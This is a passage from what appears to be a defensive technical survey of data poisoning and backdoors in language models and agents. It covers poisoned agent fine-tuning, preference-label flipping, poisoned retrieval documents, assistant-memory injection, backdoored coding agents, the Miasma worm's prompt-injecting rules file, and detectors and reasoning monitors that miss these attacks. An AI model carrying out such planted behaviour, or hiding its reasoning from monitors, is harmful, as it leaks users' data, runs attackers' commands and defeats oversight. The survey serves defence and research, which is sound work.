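Boisvert and colleagues emphasise that the poisoned agents did better on ordinary tasks than the model they started from, which could make bad data look good. On τ-Bench, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 23% to 35% after fine-tuning with 5% poison. Fine-tuning on clean records alone raised it to 42%, so the improvement came from the clean records. The poison may have reduced that improvement, but the gap between 35% and 42% could also be chance, and the agent trained through the compromised tool scored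 44%. Ordinary test scores are therefore no more useful for detecting poison here than they were for pretraining.

The results on clean fine-tuning are less alarming than they look. The researchers started with a very strong backdoor, planted using data that was half poison. On τ-Bench, they then fully fine-tuned the model on at most 5,000 clean examples, at a tenth of the learning rate used to plant the backdoor. Two passes over that data take only about 310 steps. When Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned for 3,000 steps, backdoors that had worked every time then worked only 7% to 20% of the time.

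BadAgent, an earlier attack described in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, has a similar limitation. It used at most 500 poisoned examples, and its success rate generally stayed above 90% after clean fine-tuning, but half of the fine-tuning data in the main experiments was poisoned. Neither study shows how long a backdoor lasts when 2% of the records are poisoned.

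Boisvert and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, but they expect that it wouldn't remove the backdoor if the developer rewards only task completion, because the agent leaks the data and still completes the task. The same reasoning applies to the common practice of cleaning agent records by keeping only the successful ones.

### What screening and monitoring caught

Boisvert and colleagues screened the poisoned records with LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian, two guardrail models meant to detect unsafe content. Both flagged poisoned records about as often as clean ones, or less often. The guardrails did little better when they monitored the finished agents. On τ-Bench, they had almost no effect on the 7-billion-parameter agent. On WebArena, LlamaFirewall reduced the attack's success rate against one agent from 100% to 81%, and Granite Guardian reduced it to 95%.

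The researchers also tried Watch the Weights, a detector that looks for unusual patterns inside a fine-tuned model, and used three versions of GPT-5 to judge the agents' actions.

| Detector | τ-Bench recall | τ-Bench false positives | WebArena recall | WebArena false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the Weights | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 nano | 88% | 59% | 89% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 89% | 100% | 0% |
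| GPT-5 | 23% | 34% | 29% | 0% |

Watch the Weights achieved perfect recall only by flagging nearly everything. Boisvert and colleagues attribute this to the data they used to calibrate it. For τ-Bench, they used mostly general tool-use examples, so ordinary airline tasks looked abnormal. Calibrating the detector on the agent's real work might help, but they don't report testing this.

The judges did much better on WebArena than on τ-Bench. Boisvert and colleagues explain that a call to an outside server isn't malicious in itself, so a judge has to know what the user wanted before it can recognise a leak. The researchers also told the WebArena judges, but not the τ-Bench judges, to look for attempts to send data out, which may be another reason for the difference. The most capable judge missed most of the leaks in both environments, so paying for a stronger model may not help.

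A simpler check might have worked, though the researchers didn't test it. In both environments, the planted action sent data to a destination the real task didn't require. A program can list every outside address and tool in the records, and a person can then look into the unfamiliar ones.

### Flipping preference labels at the least cost

A person who labels preference data can usually choose which of two answers is better but can't change the answers themselves. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) calculated the smallest number of labels an attacker must flip to produce a chosen reward model.

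They assume that the reward model describes each answer with n numerical features and scores it with a weighted sum. The developer sets the weights by training on N comparisons. Each comparison affects the weights through the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's, and two sets of verdicts produce the same reward model if these differences add up to the same totals. If one comparison has a feature difference twice as large as each of two others, and in the same direction, flipping its verdict has the same effect as flipping both of theirs.

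An attacker can use this to save effort. If d lists the changes to the verdicts in an existing plan, the cheapest equivalent plan z solves:

Minimise Σ|zᵢ| subject to Φz = Φd

Φ is a table of the feature differences, with one row per feature and one column per comparison. Each verdict, written as a probability, must also stay between 0 and 1. The problem has N unknowns and n equations, so the attacker generally has a choice only when comparisons outnumber features. Kusaka and colleagues prove that solving it gives the minimum cost, and they derive a lower bound. If v is the part of d that affects the reward model, then:

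Minimum cost ≥ Σvᵢ² / max|vᵢ|

A defender could use this bound to estimate how many untrusted labels it can tolerate. But the proof assumes an idealised setting in which the attacker sees every label, knows the features and can change a verdict by a fractional amount, while the developer trains only the final weights and finds the exact optimum. Developers often train the whole model, and the proof then does not guarantee that the attack will produce the intended result.

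In tests on synthetic data, the savings appeared once there were about five comparisons per feature. Kusaka and colleagues then used three public datasets to test their method on an existing attack that flips 5% of verdicts to make a model's answers longer.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Reduction in flips |
|---|---|---|
| Social-Reasoning-RLHF | 3,820 | None |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | 8–13% |
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | 20–30% |

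On the smallest dataset, there was no reduction in the number of flips needed, because the models had more features than there were training comparisons. On the other two, the reduction grew with the ratio of comparisons to features. A larger dataset therefore lowers the share of verdicts the attacker has to flip, but not necessarily the number. On HH-RLHF, 5% is about 8,000 flips, and the largest reduction brings that down to about 5,600. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the largest reduction is from about 3,700 flips to 3,200.

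The attack that needed fewer flips was sometimes weaker. In the test with the largest reduction in flips, answers became 27% longer, compared with 55% under the original attack. An attack that needs thousands of flips is more realistic for a labelling company or an organised group than for one worker, unless that worker does an unusually large share of the labelling.

### Documents that change answers without training

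Many assistants look up stored documents before answering, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. A retriever converts the question and each stored passage into a list of numbers, picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and gives them to the model. A false passage can change an answer as soon as it enters the store. It doesn't change the model's weights, so deleting the passage should end the effect.

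*PoisonedRAG* (2024) added five short texts for each target question to a retrieval store of 2.68 million texts, and the model then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. In two larger stores, of 5.2 and 8.8 million texts, the rates were 99% and 91%. But the system also retrieved five texts per question, nearly all of them poisoned, so the model had almost no correct text to compare them with.

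*DenialRAG* (2026) considers an attack with one poisoned document more realistic than an attack with several. An outsider may be able to edit one public paragraph or one entry in a company's knowledge base, but can't reliably control several documents. When Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, allowed one poisoned document per question, the *PoisonedRAG* method changed only 48% of answers. Part of the drop comes from stricter scoring, since Qian counted an answer only if it endorsed the false claim, not if it merely contained the target words.

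Qian's own attack adapts a relevant passage so that it contains the false claim, still reads naturally and still ranks highly. Qian tested it on stores of different sizes.

| Passages in the store | Poisoned passage reaches the top ten | Model gives the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 1 million | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 10 million | 77.8% | 46.2% |
| 21 million | 74.2% | 41.5% |

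When the store grew 210-fold, the poisoned passage's chance of reaching the top ten fell by only 12 percentage points, and the share of changed answers fell by 18 points. Qian suggests that correct passages can reduce the poisoned passage's influence even when the retriever finds it.

These figures may overstate how well the attack works. When Qian removed the false claim from the poisoned passages, 21.3% of answers still counted as successes. The attacker also had full access to the retriever. On five other retrievers, the same passages reached the top ten 65% of the time on average and changed 39% of answers.

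### How far the likeness to pretraining goes

Adding clean text does little to weaken either kind of attack. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents worked just as well in a much larger training set, and Qian's passages lost only some of their effect in a much larger store. But the 250 documents train a model to follow one rule, which applies to any prompt that contains the trigger. Qian used a separate passage for each question, 3,452 in all, so an attacker using this method needs more passages to change more answers.

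The causes probably differ too, because a rare trigger may have no competition in the training data, whereas a poisoned passage competes with every other passage that answers the same question. Adding good passages on subjects attackers are likely to target should therefore help more than enlarging the store in general, although Qian didn't test the two separately.

Retrieval also gives the defender more chances to intervene. In Qian's main test, the attack changed 57.5% of answers. The rate fell to 46.8% when a second model read each passage alongside the question and reordered the results, which took about an eighth of a second. Adding keyword search lowered it to 41.5%. When the system also answered from each of five passages separately and took a majority vote, the rate fell to 25.6%, but answers took six times as long.

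With ten passages, the rate fell to 21.3%, the same as Qian measured without any false claim, so the attack may have had little effect by then. An attacker who prepared for the reordering model regained about four points. Checks on the passages themselves did worse. A filter for unnatural text caught 8.7% of them, and human reviewers flagged 14.7%, compared with 7.3% of clean passages. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) summarises a larger comparison of 13 attacks and seven defences, which also found that combined defences work better than single ones but still leave some risk.

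An assistant's memory of earlier conversations is another small store, and companies are already trying to write to it. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in links sent by email. Many websites put such links behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request that also asks it to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 were real businesses seeking promotion. Microsoft counted attempts, and their success varied between assistants and over time. Even so, the attempts show that outsiders will use this kind of access when it takes almost no effort.

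### Where to start with limited time

A team that trains its own agent should begin with checks that need few resources and cover whole collections. A team that only runs a retrieval system can skip all but the first and fifth checks.

1. List everyone who can add to or edit each collection, remove access that nobody needs, and record which supplier each item came from. This would miss a dishonest contractor with a valid account and a hostile website that an agent visits.
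2. Extract every tool call and outside address from the agent records and investigate the unfamiliar ones. This would miss a leak through a tool that the agent normally uses, or planted behaviour that needs no tool, such as writing insecure code.
3. Read a random sample from each supplier, including page text that a browser would hide. About 60 records are enough for a 95% chance of seeing poison if it makes up 5% of that supplier's records, and about 150 if it makes up 2%. Finding one of 90 poisoned examples among 100,000 would take about 3,300, and the reader could still fail to recognise it.
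4. Give some preference comparisons to a second person and look for labellers who disagree with others unusually often. This would miss labellers who work together, and flips on close calls where honest people also disagree.
5. Record the source and date of every entry in retrieval stores and saved memories, and review new entries on subjects where a wrong answer could do serious harm. This would miss older entries and plausible falsehoods from a source the team trusts.
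6. Try guardrail models and other automatic detectors on harmless planted examples, and measure both recall and false positives before relying on them. A detector that passes could still miss an attack that looks different from the test.

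## Vetting models, code and tools supplied by others

A team that checks every record it trains on can still download a model that already contains planted behaviour. Most developers start from a model someone else trained, attach an adapter from another supplier and run both on software that hundreds of strangers maintain.

Attackers who use this supply chain have no crawlers or filters to get past, but they do need other people to adopt what they publish. For a poisoned model, a rough estimate of the damage is:

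Compromised systems = downloads × share put to use × share that meet the trigger × attack success rate

If 10,000 people download a backdoored model, a tenth of them run agents on it, 1% of those agents encounter the trigger, and the backdoor works 90% of the time, the attacker compromises nine systems. These inputs are only illustrative, but the attacker's training costs would be the same for ten downloads as for 10,000. An attacker can also increase the share of agents that encounter the trigger by putting it where many will read it, such as in a popular code repository.

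Malicious software usually needs no trigger, and it can arrive through packages the developer never chose. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that agent frameworks depend on dozens of Python packages. If a system uses 60 packages and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying malicious code at some point in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or about 6%. In practice the risks aren't independent, because an attacker who steals one account can corrupt many packages at once. Microsoft describes a worm called ChainDrop that hid in more than 400 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, and spread by publishing malicious updates.

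### Weights, model files and surrounding software

People use "backdoored model" for several different attacks, which need different defences.

| What the attacker corrupts | When it does harm | What an inspector could see |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | When the trigger appears, perhaps months later | Numbers with no obvious meaning |
| The file that holds the model | When someone opens it | Malicious code |
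| Software around the model | When someone installs it, runs it or opens a project | Malicious code or settings |

*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that defensive work on downloaded models has concentrated on malicious files. Developers now have safer file formats and scanners that look for hidden code, but neither shows how the model behaves when it runs. A clean scan is therefore good evidence that a file is safe to open, but it provides almost none about whether the model is safe to use.

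Malicious code can also put a backdoor in a model. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes code that comes with a model and runs while the victim fine-tunes it. The code searches the training data for passwords and keys and trains the model to reveal them in response to a trigger. This works even if the downloaded weights contain no backdoor.

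### Coding agents with a backdoor in the weights

In *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned that poisoned datasets and checkpoints could make coding agents run an attacker's commands. Three of those Microsoft researchers also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which describes a detailed test of poisoned checkpoints. Boisvert and colleagues had already used poisoned weights to make agents leak data, but on simpler tasks.

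Syros and colleagues fine-tuned two open Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, that a developer could run on an ordinary computer. The training data contained about 2,400 records of a larger model solving coding tasks correctly, plus poisoned records in which the agent came across a trigger in something it read and then issued a malicious command. They paired each poisoned record with a clean copy without the trigger, so that the model would learn to react to the trigger and not to its surroundings.

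Three models each had a different malicious behaviour planted in them. One deleted the user's project, one made the computer send the attacker every command the user typed, and one let the attacker connect to the machine. In the last two cases the agent also carried on with the user's task, so its final answer could look normal.

The researchers then gave the agents harmless tasks in five public code repositories unlike the training data, with the trigger in a file name or a file's contents.

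| Poisoned records | Share of all records | Success on familiar tasks | Success in unfamiliar repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 240 | Up to 8% | Some | None |
| 600 | 17% | 86–100% | 33–63% |
| 1,200 | 25% | 86–100% | 84–95% |

The ranges cover both models and all three behaviours, except in the first row, where the researchers tested only the behaviour that leaked commands. Syros and colleagues report the poison rates in the last two rows as 25% and 50%, because they divide the number of poisoned records by the number of clean records alone.

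Needing 1,200 records is no obstacle for someone who publishes a model, but it might be for someone who supplies part of a dataset. The first row is mildly reassuring about dataset suppliers, though the experiment can't show whether 240 records were too few or 8% was too small a share. Boisvert and colleagues needed only about 80 to 200 records, but they mostly tested their agents on the same kind of work the agents were trained on. An attack will probably need fewer records when the agent's real tasks resemble the poisoned ones.

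Averages also hide wide variation between repositories. With 600 poisoned records, the smaller model never ran the malicious command in 60 runs on one repository, but ran it in 56 of 60 on another. A tester who used only the first repository would have concluded that the model was safe, even after trying the right trigger.

The attack depended on the model's written reasoning. In the poisoned records, the model noted the trigger before acting on it. When the researchers removed those notes, the attack's success rate in unfamiliar repositories fell from 95% to 1% for the smaller model and from 84% to zero for the larger one. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning might therefore catch this version of the attack. Syros and colleagues warn that such monitoring may not keep working, and cite work in which a poisoned model's written reasoning looked innocent while the model did what the attacker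 wanted.

### Why a good benchmark score doesn't help the buyer

The results from Syros and colleagues only partly support their claim that a poisoned model can beat the clean original on standard benchmarks, which would give people a reason to adopt it. Planting the backdoor lowered scores, so they then briefly trained the models with reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks. On a test of command-line work, the smaller model scored 31.0% originally, 24.1% after poisoning and 35.6% after 12 steps of reinforcement learning. The larger model fell from 40.9% to 35.8%, and recovered only to 36.5% after 22 steps. It beat the original only when the researchers left out runs that hit the time limit.

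The original models received none of this extra training, so, as with Boisvert and colleagues' agents, the poison didn't cause the gain. But a buyer sees only the final score. Even the larger model's seven-point drop on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, wouldn't indicate a backdoor, since fine-tuning small coding models on clean data can lower their scores by about five points.

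The reinforcement learning left the backdoor almost unchanged, at 96% for the smaller model and 84% for the larger. But the training was brief, as in the earlier persistence experiments.

The researchers also made a backdoor that depended on the harness, the software that shows a model its tools and carries out its commands. It worked when the agent ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with one particular tool available. The success rate was 63% for the smaller model and 95% for the larger, and it fell to zero for both when the researchers removed that tool or switched to another harness. A buyer should therefore test a model in the exact setup it will run in, including tools that seem irrelevant, because a stripped-down test environment could hide such a backdoor.

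Ordinary use might still expose a badly made backdoor. In one configuration, the larger model ran the malicious command in a quarter of the runs on one repository without the trigger. Most of the other poisoned models never ran it in tests without the trigger.

Planting the backdoor took only one data-centre GPU, and the reinforcement learning used only four. Two company demonstrations also suggest that the work isn't hard. Goldberg, in *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, describes planting a backdoor that responds to an ordinary request about meetings. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, used an adapter to plant one in each of five open models with different designs. The company behind Mada's post sells code security, so the company has a commercial interest in the threat.

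An attacker may not need poisoned records. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) presents Lazarus, a method that rewires neurons the model hardly uses. The method requires no retraining, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can be enough, though AI agents can sometimes find the edits. A defender therefore shouldn't use a count of poisoned records to judge the risk from downloaded weights. Kobie's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (2026) reports that Microsoft had not seen the technique in real attacks.

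### Malicious files, templates and reused names

Attacks through model files have already happened. Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. A program that opens the file carries out those instructions, which can include an attacker's own. *Model-as-a-Trojan* cites the security company JFrog, which found malicious pickle files on public model-sharing sites in 2024. The model in such a file may work normally. The attack harms the person who opens the file, whose computer may hold the keys to training data and cloud accounts.

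Attackers can also exploit names on these sites. If a site lets someone register a name that its former owner has given up, every script that still downloads by that name will fetch the new owner's files. Expired domains in image datasets create the same weakness. Similarly, a name that differs from a famous one by a single letter can lead careless users to download the wrong files.

Some attacks use the chat template, a part of the download that few people read. The template arranges a conversation into the format a model expects, and model files often include one. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) showed that an attacker can change a model's answers by hiding instructions in the template, without altering the weights. Pillar Security, which published that work, and a researcher from Fujitsu later tested template backdoors on 18 open models and four of the programs that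 people use to run them. Templates are short and readable, so a defender can compare the one in a download with the original developer's version, which is much easier than looking for a backdoor in billions of weights.

In October 2026, Pillar Security announced BadEngram, an attack in which the backdoor is in the open-weight model itself, according to The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026). Pillar sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits when customers worry about such attacks. The outlet drafted its article from the company's announcement, so the article adds no independent evidence of how serious the threat is.

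### What the Miasma worm did

The largest recent incident came through software around models. A worm called Miasma steals passwords and access keys from developers' computers, then uses them to copy itself into other projects. It did not alter any AI model, but it spread partly through AI coding tools, and the keys it stole could open the systems where developers keep models and data.

*AI Security Incident Case*, by the security company NSFOCUS, gives the fullest timeline. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) adds Microsoft's response, and ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* (2026) covers the later attack on npm.

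| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 May | Attackers publish a malicious version of durabletask, a Microsoft package for Python |
| 1 June | Miasma infects 32 Red Hat packages, in over 90 versions |
| 2 June | Microsoft publishes an analysis of the Red Hat attack |
| 3 June | Miasma infects 57 more npm packages |
| 5 June | Attackers add malicious files to durabletask's repository on GitHub, a code-hosting site that Microsoft owns |
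| 5 June | Hours later, GitHub disables 73 Microsoft repositories |
| 24 June | Attackers use a stolen npm account to replace more than 20 package versions |

In the attack of 5 June, the attackers added settings files for four coding tools to the repository, so the malware could run without anyone installing a package. The files for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code made the tool run the malware when a developer opened the project. The file for Cursor was a rules file with an instruction for the AI agent to run the malware as part of setting up the project, which is prompt injection. NSFOCUS stresses that the attackers exploited no software flaw, because the tools followed their settings.

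GitHub's automated sweep took 105 seconds to disable the Microsoft repositories hit by the Miasma worm. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, a forensic analysis, shows that the malicious files had been in place for hours by then. News reports often misread these timings. The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* reported that GitHub contained the attack within 105 seconds, but that figure doesn't measure the worm's speed or how long it took anyone to notice. A better sign of the attackers' speed is the incident of 24 June, when their automated process updated all the malicious packages in under three seconds.

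GitHub disabled 73 repositories, but the number that carried the worm may differ. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the notices on the disabled pages cited a breach of GitHub's terms of service. Microsoft told Expert Insights that it had removed some repositories while it investigated "potential malicious content", and had since restored them all. It also warned a small number of customers who might have downloaded something from them.

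Defenders' easiest chance to respond faster came between the two attacks on durabletask. The attackers got in through the same contributor account on 19 May and again 17 days later, on 5 June. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* blames credentials that nobody had changed since the first theft. NSFOCUS says the worm may instead have stolen new ones. NSFOCUS also warns that the malware could wipe a developer's files if someone cancelled a particular access token, so a response team should copy the machine's disk before cancelling anything.

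### From stolen keys to poisoned data

The accounts of Miasma describe theft, not tampering with training data. But the worm looked for cloud keys, and someone with write access to a developer's storage could add poisoned documents after the last cleaning step. That would avoid every obstacle to placing them, including the need to post 6,300 comments. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens each come to about 1.7 megabytes, at four characters per token, in a training set of about a terabyte.

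The developer can guard against this with little effort. It can record a hash of every data file after cleaning, keep the hashes on a system with separate passwords, and check the files against them just before training. This would catch any later edit, but not poison that was already in the files.

Other software around a model can expose the same keys. Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, report attacks on LiteLLM, a gateway that passes a company's requests to different AI models. Attackers stole credentials and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Because a gateway handles every prompt and answer, an intruder could in principle change answers without touching a model. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses a fake add-on that used a trusted name to gain lasting remote access.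 The "backdoor" in the title is a hidden way into a computer, not planted behaviour in a model.

### What each check proves

No single check covers all of these attacks. The table shows how six common checks perform against a poisoned model from its real publisher, malicious code in a model file, and the infected Red Hat packages.

| Check | Poisoned model | Code in a model file | Red Hat packages |
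|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Shows who uses it | Shows who uses it | Shows who uses them |
| Pinned version | Doesn't help | Helps if the team pinned a clean file | Helps if the team pinned a clean version |
| Safe file format | Doesn't help | Stops it | Doesn't help |
| Signature | Doesn't help | Helps if someone else altered the file | Doesn't help |
| Provenance record | Helps only if it covers training | Helps if someone else altered the file | Doesn't help |
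| Isolated loading | Rarely helps | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

Vetting starts with an inventory, because a team can check only what it knows it uses. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* lists model checkpoints, software packages, prompt templates and training datasets. A team should add adapters, chat templates, gateways and the extensions on developers' computers, since Miasma ran on those computers. For each item, the team should record the source, the exact version and the passwords or keys the item can reach. The inventory lets the team find out quickly whether it installed one of the 90 bad Red Hat versions, but it doesn't show that anything is safe.

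Pinning means requesting one exact version, preferably by its hash, instead of the newest. It shows that the team is using the file it reviewed, provided that the software compares the file it receives with the pinned version. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers disclosed that four leading coding agents requested pinned versions of plugins but never verified that the code they received matched.

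A pin also keeps a team on a bad version if that is the version it pinned. Teams can reduce that risk by waiting several days before adopting routine updates. Microsoft published its analysis of the Red Hat packages a day after the attack, so a team with a one-week delay would probably have avoided them. Urgent security fixes are an exception, and somebody should review and install them at once.

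A safe file format such as safetensors stores the weights as plain numbers with a short description of their layout, so opening the file runs no code from it. But some models come with separate programs that the user must run to load them, and the format doesn't protect against those. A team should refuse such programs by default and read the code of any it needs before running it.

To sign a model, the publisher computes a hash of the model file and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature. If it is valid, and nobody has stolen the private key, it shows who published the model and that nobody has changed it since. It also gives some protection against reused names, because the new owner of a name won't have the old owner's key.

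A signature is not evidence of how a model behaves. An attacker can sign a poisoned model under their own name, and an honest company can sign one without knowing that a stranger poisoned its pretraining data. Attackers can also take over a legitimate publishing process, as they did with the Red Hat packages. Their malicious code carried authentic signatures, so it got past scanners that treated signed packages as safe.

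Provenance records go further by stating which source code and build system produced a file. The Red Hat packages had these too, in a standard format called SLSA. The records correctly showed that Red Hat's own system had published the packages, but the attackers controlled that system at the time. A provenance record can expose a package built elsewhere, but it can't show that the people using the official system were authorised to use it.

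A useful record for a model would identify its base model and training code and give hashes of its datasets, so that a buyer could see whether a suspect dataset was used. Verifying the record is much harder than for ordinary software, which an outsider can often rebuild and compare with the published version. Repeating the pretraining of the 13-billion-parameter model would cost around $40,000, and small differences in how GPUs do arithmetic could produce different weights even if the publisher had been honest. For most models, the buyer has to trust the publisher's account of the training.

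Isolated loading means opening a new model or package on a separate, disposable machine that has no network connection and no real passwords. Any malicious code then has little to steal. The team can also log any attempt to reach an outside address or read unexpected files. A test that finds nothing suspicious shows only that nothing happened under those conditions. It can't rule out a backdoor in the weights, as Syros and colleagues demonstrated with the backdoor that stayed dormant whenever one tool was missing.

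Some isolation should therefore continue after the tests. An agent in daily use rarely needs access to every file, key and website that its user can reach. Limiting it to one project and a short list of approved addresses would make stolen data much harder to send out, whatever the model's weights contain. The agent could still delete the project, so the team also needs backups that the agent can't reach.

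## Detecting and removing planted behaviour

Restricting an agent and keeping backups limit the damage from a backdoor but leave the backdoor in place. Removing it is easiest before training, while the poison is still text that the developer can delete. After training, the developer has to find the backdoor among billions of weights, or try to remove it without finding it.

### How much a filter has to catch

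A filter that caught 60% of 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, which was too few for the attack to work in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Even a mediocre filter could therefore stop an attacker who had placed only just enough documents.

Attackers can respond to a filter with recall r by placing 1/(1 − r) times as many documents. The table's last column starts from the earlier estimate of 6,300 comments, which rests on assumptions that favour the attacker.

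| Filter's recall | Documents needed to get 250 through | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 250 | 6,300 |
| 60% | 625 | 16,000 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 63,000 |
| 99% | 25,000 | 630,000 |

Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall because a small amount of poison is enough for an attack to succeed. Whether they are right depends on how much poison the attacker can supply. To leave at most s of M poisoned documents, a filter needs a recall of at least 1 − s/M. If 100 poisoned documents do no harm, the filter needs 60% recall against an attacker who places 250, 96% against one who places 2,500 and 99.96% against one who places 250,000.

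Their own results suggest that a weaker filter can still make an attack much harder, though a developer needs near-perfect recall to rule out a backdoor when the attacker has plenty of poison. In the run they used for comparison, about 500,000 documents with the rare trigger made the largest agent run the planted command on 20% of prompts, counting 32 tries at each. With 50,000 documents, the number a filter with 90% recall would have left, the figure was 0.8%. These are single runs, and only for the rare trigger.

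A filter also throws away good text. Suppose the 260 billion tokens come in 260 million documents. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the developer loses 260,000 clean documents. That is negligible if they are spread evenly over all subjects, but it could matter if they are concentrated in a few. A filter that looks for text telling readers to run a command would wrongly remove software manuals most often, and those are needed to train a coding agent.

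The false positives also make the filter nearly useless for detecting an attack. With 90% recall, it would flag 225 poisoned documents along with the 260,000 clean ones, so a reviewer would read over 1,100 documents for each poisoned one. The number of flagged documents would be about the same without an attack. In practice, the developer would delete everything the filter flagged without learning whether anyone had tried to poison the model.

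### Poison that gives a filter little to find

Standard web cleaning and synthetic rewriting remove some poison, even though they aren't designed to detect it. Filters that are designed to detect poison usually check for something odd, such as a rare string or an imitation of a chat. Hu and colleagues expect such filters to have few signs to detect when the poison is ordinary prose and the trigger is ordinary text.

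Even a developer who learned an attack's trigger might not find the poisoned documents by searching for it. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can teach a model a secret response to a secret prompt without either appearing in the training corpus.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described a related effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They gave a model a preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference, even though the researchers had filtered the data and nothing in it referred to owls. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models, so it is a poor tool for an outsider who wants to poison a future model. It is a more realistic problem for a developer who trains a new version of a model on text from an older version,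 because a hidden fault could carry over through text that looks harmless.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

If a model has already been trained on poisoned data, the developer can examine the finished model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model's weights and outputs. The scanner needs no further training and works in four steps.

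1. Get the model to repeat its training data. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Poisoned models often reproduce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. Find strings that keep coming up. The scanner groups similar outputs and collects the fragments that occur in at least a third of the members of the largest group.
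3. Score the fragments. The scanner puts short pieces of them in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model's internal behaviour changes.
4. Test the ten best candidates. The model answers a set of ordinary prompts with and without each candidate. If one of them changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in the third step combines three signals, averaged over several prompts:

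Score of candidate x = average of [γ × A(x) + δ × H(x) + ζ × B(x)]

A(x) measures how strongly the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate's tokens. In poisoned models this is unusually low for the real trigger, as if the model handled the trigger separately from the rest of the text. H(x) is the entropy of the output, which is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next. B(x) is the log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate, scaled by vocabulary size. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each signal counts. A low score is suspicious because a trigger makes the model more certain of its answer and less likely to give its usual one.

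The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model answer with a fixed sentence, and five of six that made it write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. The poisoned models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, so the running example falls within the tested range.

These results are good, but the 47 models contained only two different triggers, one for each behaviour. They show that the scanner works across models, but not that it would work on other triggers. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. Finding no false alarms among them is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 21%. Even a 1% rate would be a problem for a public model library. If 10 of 10,000 models were poisoned, a scan would find about nine of them and raise about 100 false alarms.

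Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. That is fair for the search but less so for the final test, where they compared answers for similarity to find the fixed sentence and counted security flaws to find insecure code. Someone who doesn't know what the attacker wanted would need a test for each behaviour they were worried about.

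The scanner also benefits from imprecise triggers. Part of a trigger was often enough to set off the backdoor, and in the smallest model a single token worked about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could remove this imprecision through training. Further training on clean text may also remove it by accident, as it did in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

### Whether the scanner would find poison from the web

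Bullwinkel and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning models on data in which half the examples were poisoned. Models just trained on over a thousand examples containing the same trigger can be expected to repeat it. On average, 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and task.

Pretraining poison is far more diluted. At 1,680 tokens per document, 250 poisoned documents are about one in 620,000 in the running example. If the model reproduced its training documents in proportion to their number, fewer than one scan in a thousand would find a poisoned document among its 510 outputs. Even if the model reproduced poison a thousand times more readily than clean text, a scan would find less than one poisoned document on average, and the second step needs a string that recurs. The marker for a user's message would help little, because the poison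 never appeared after it. A developer could sample many more outputs, but this calculation suggests that the published settings are unsuitable for web poison.

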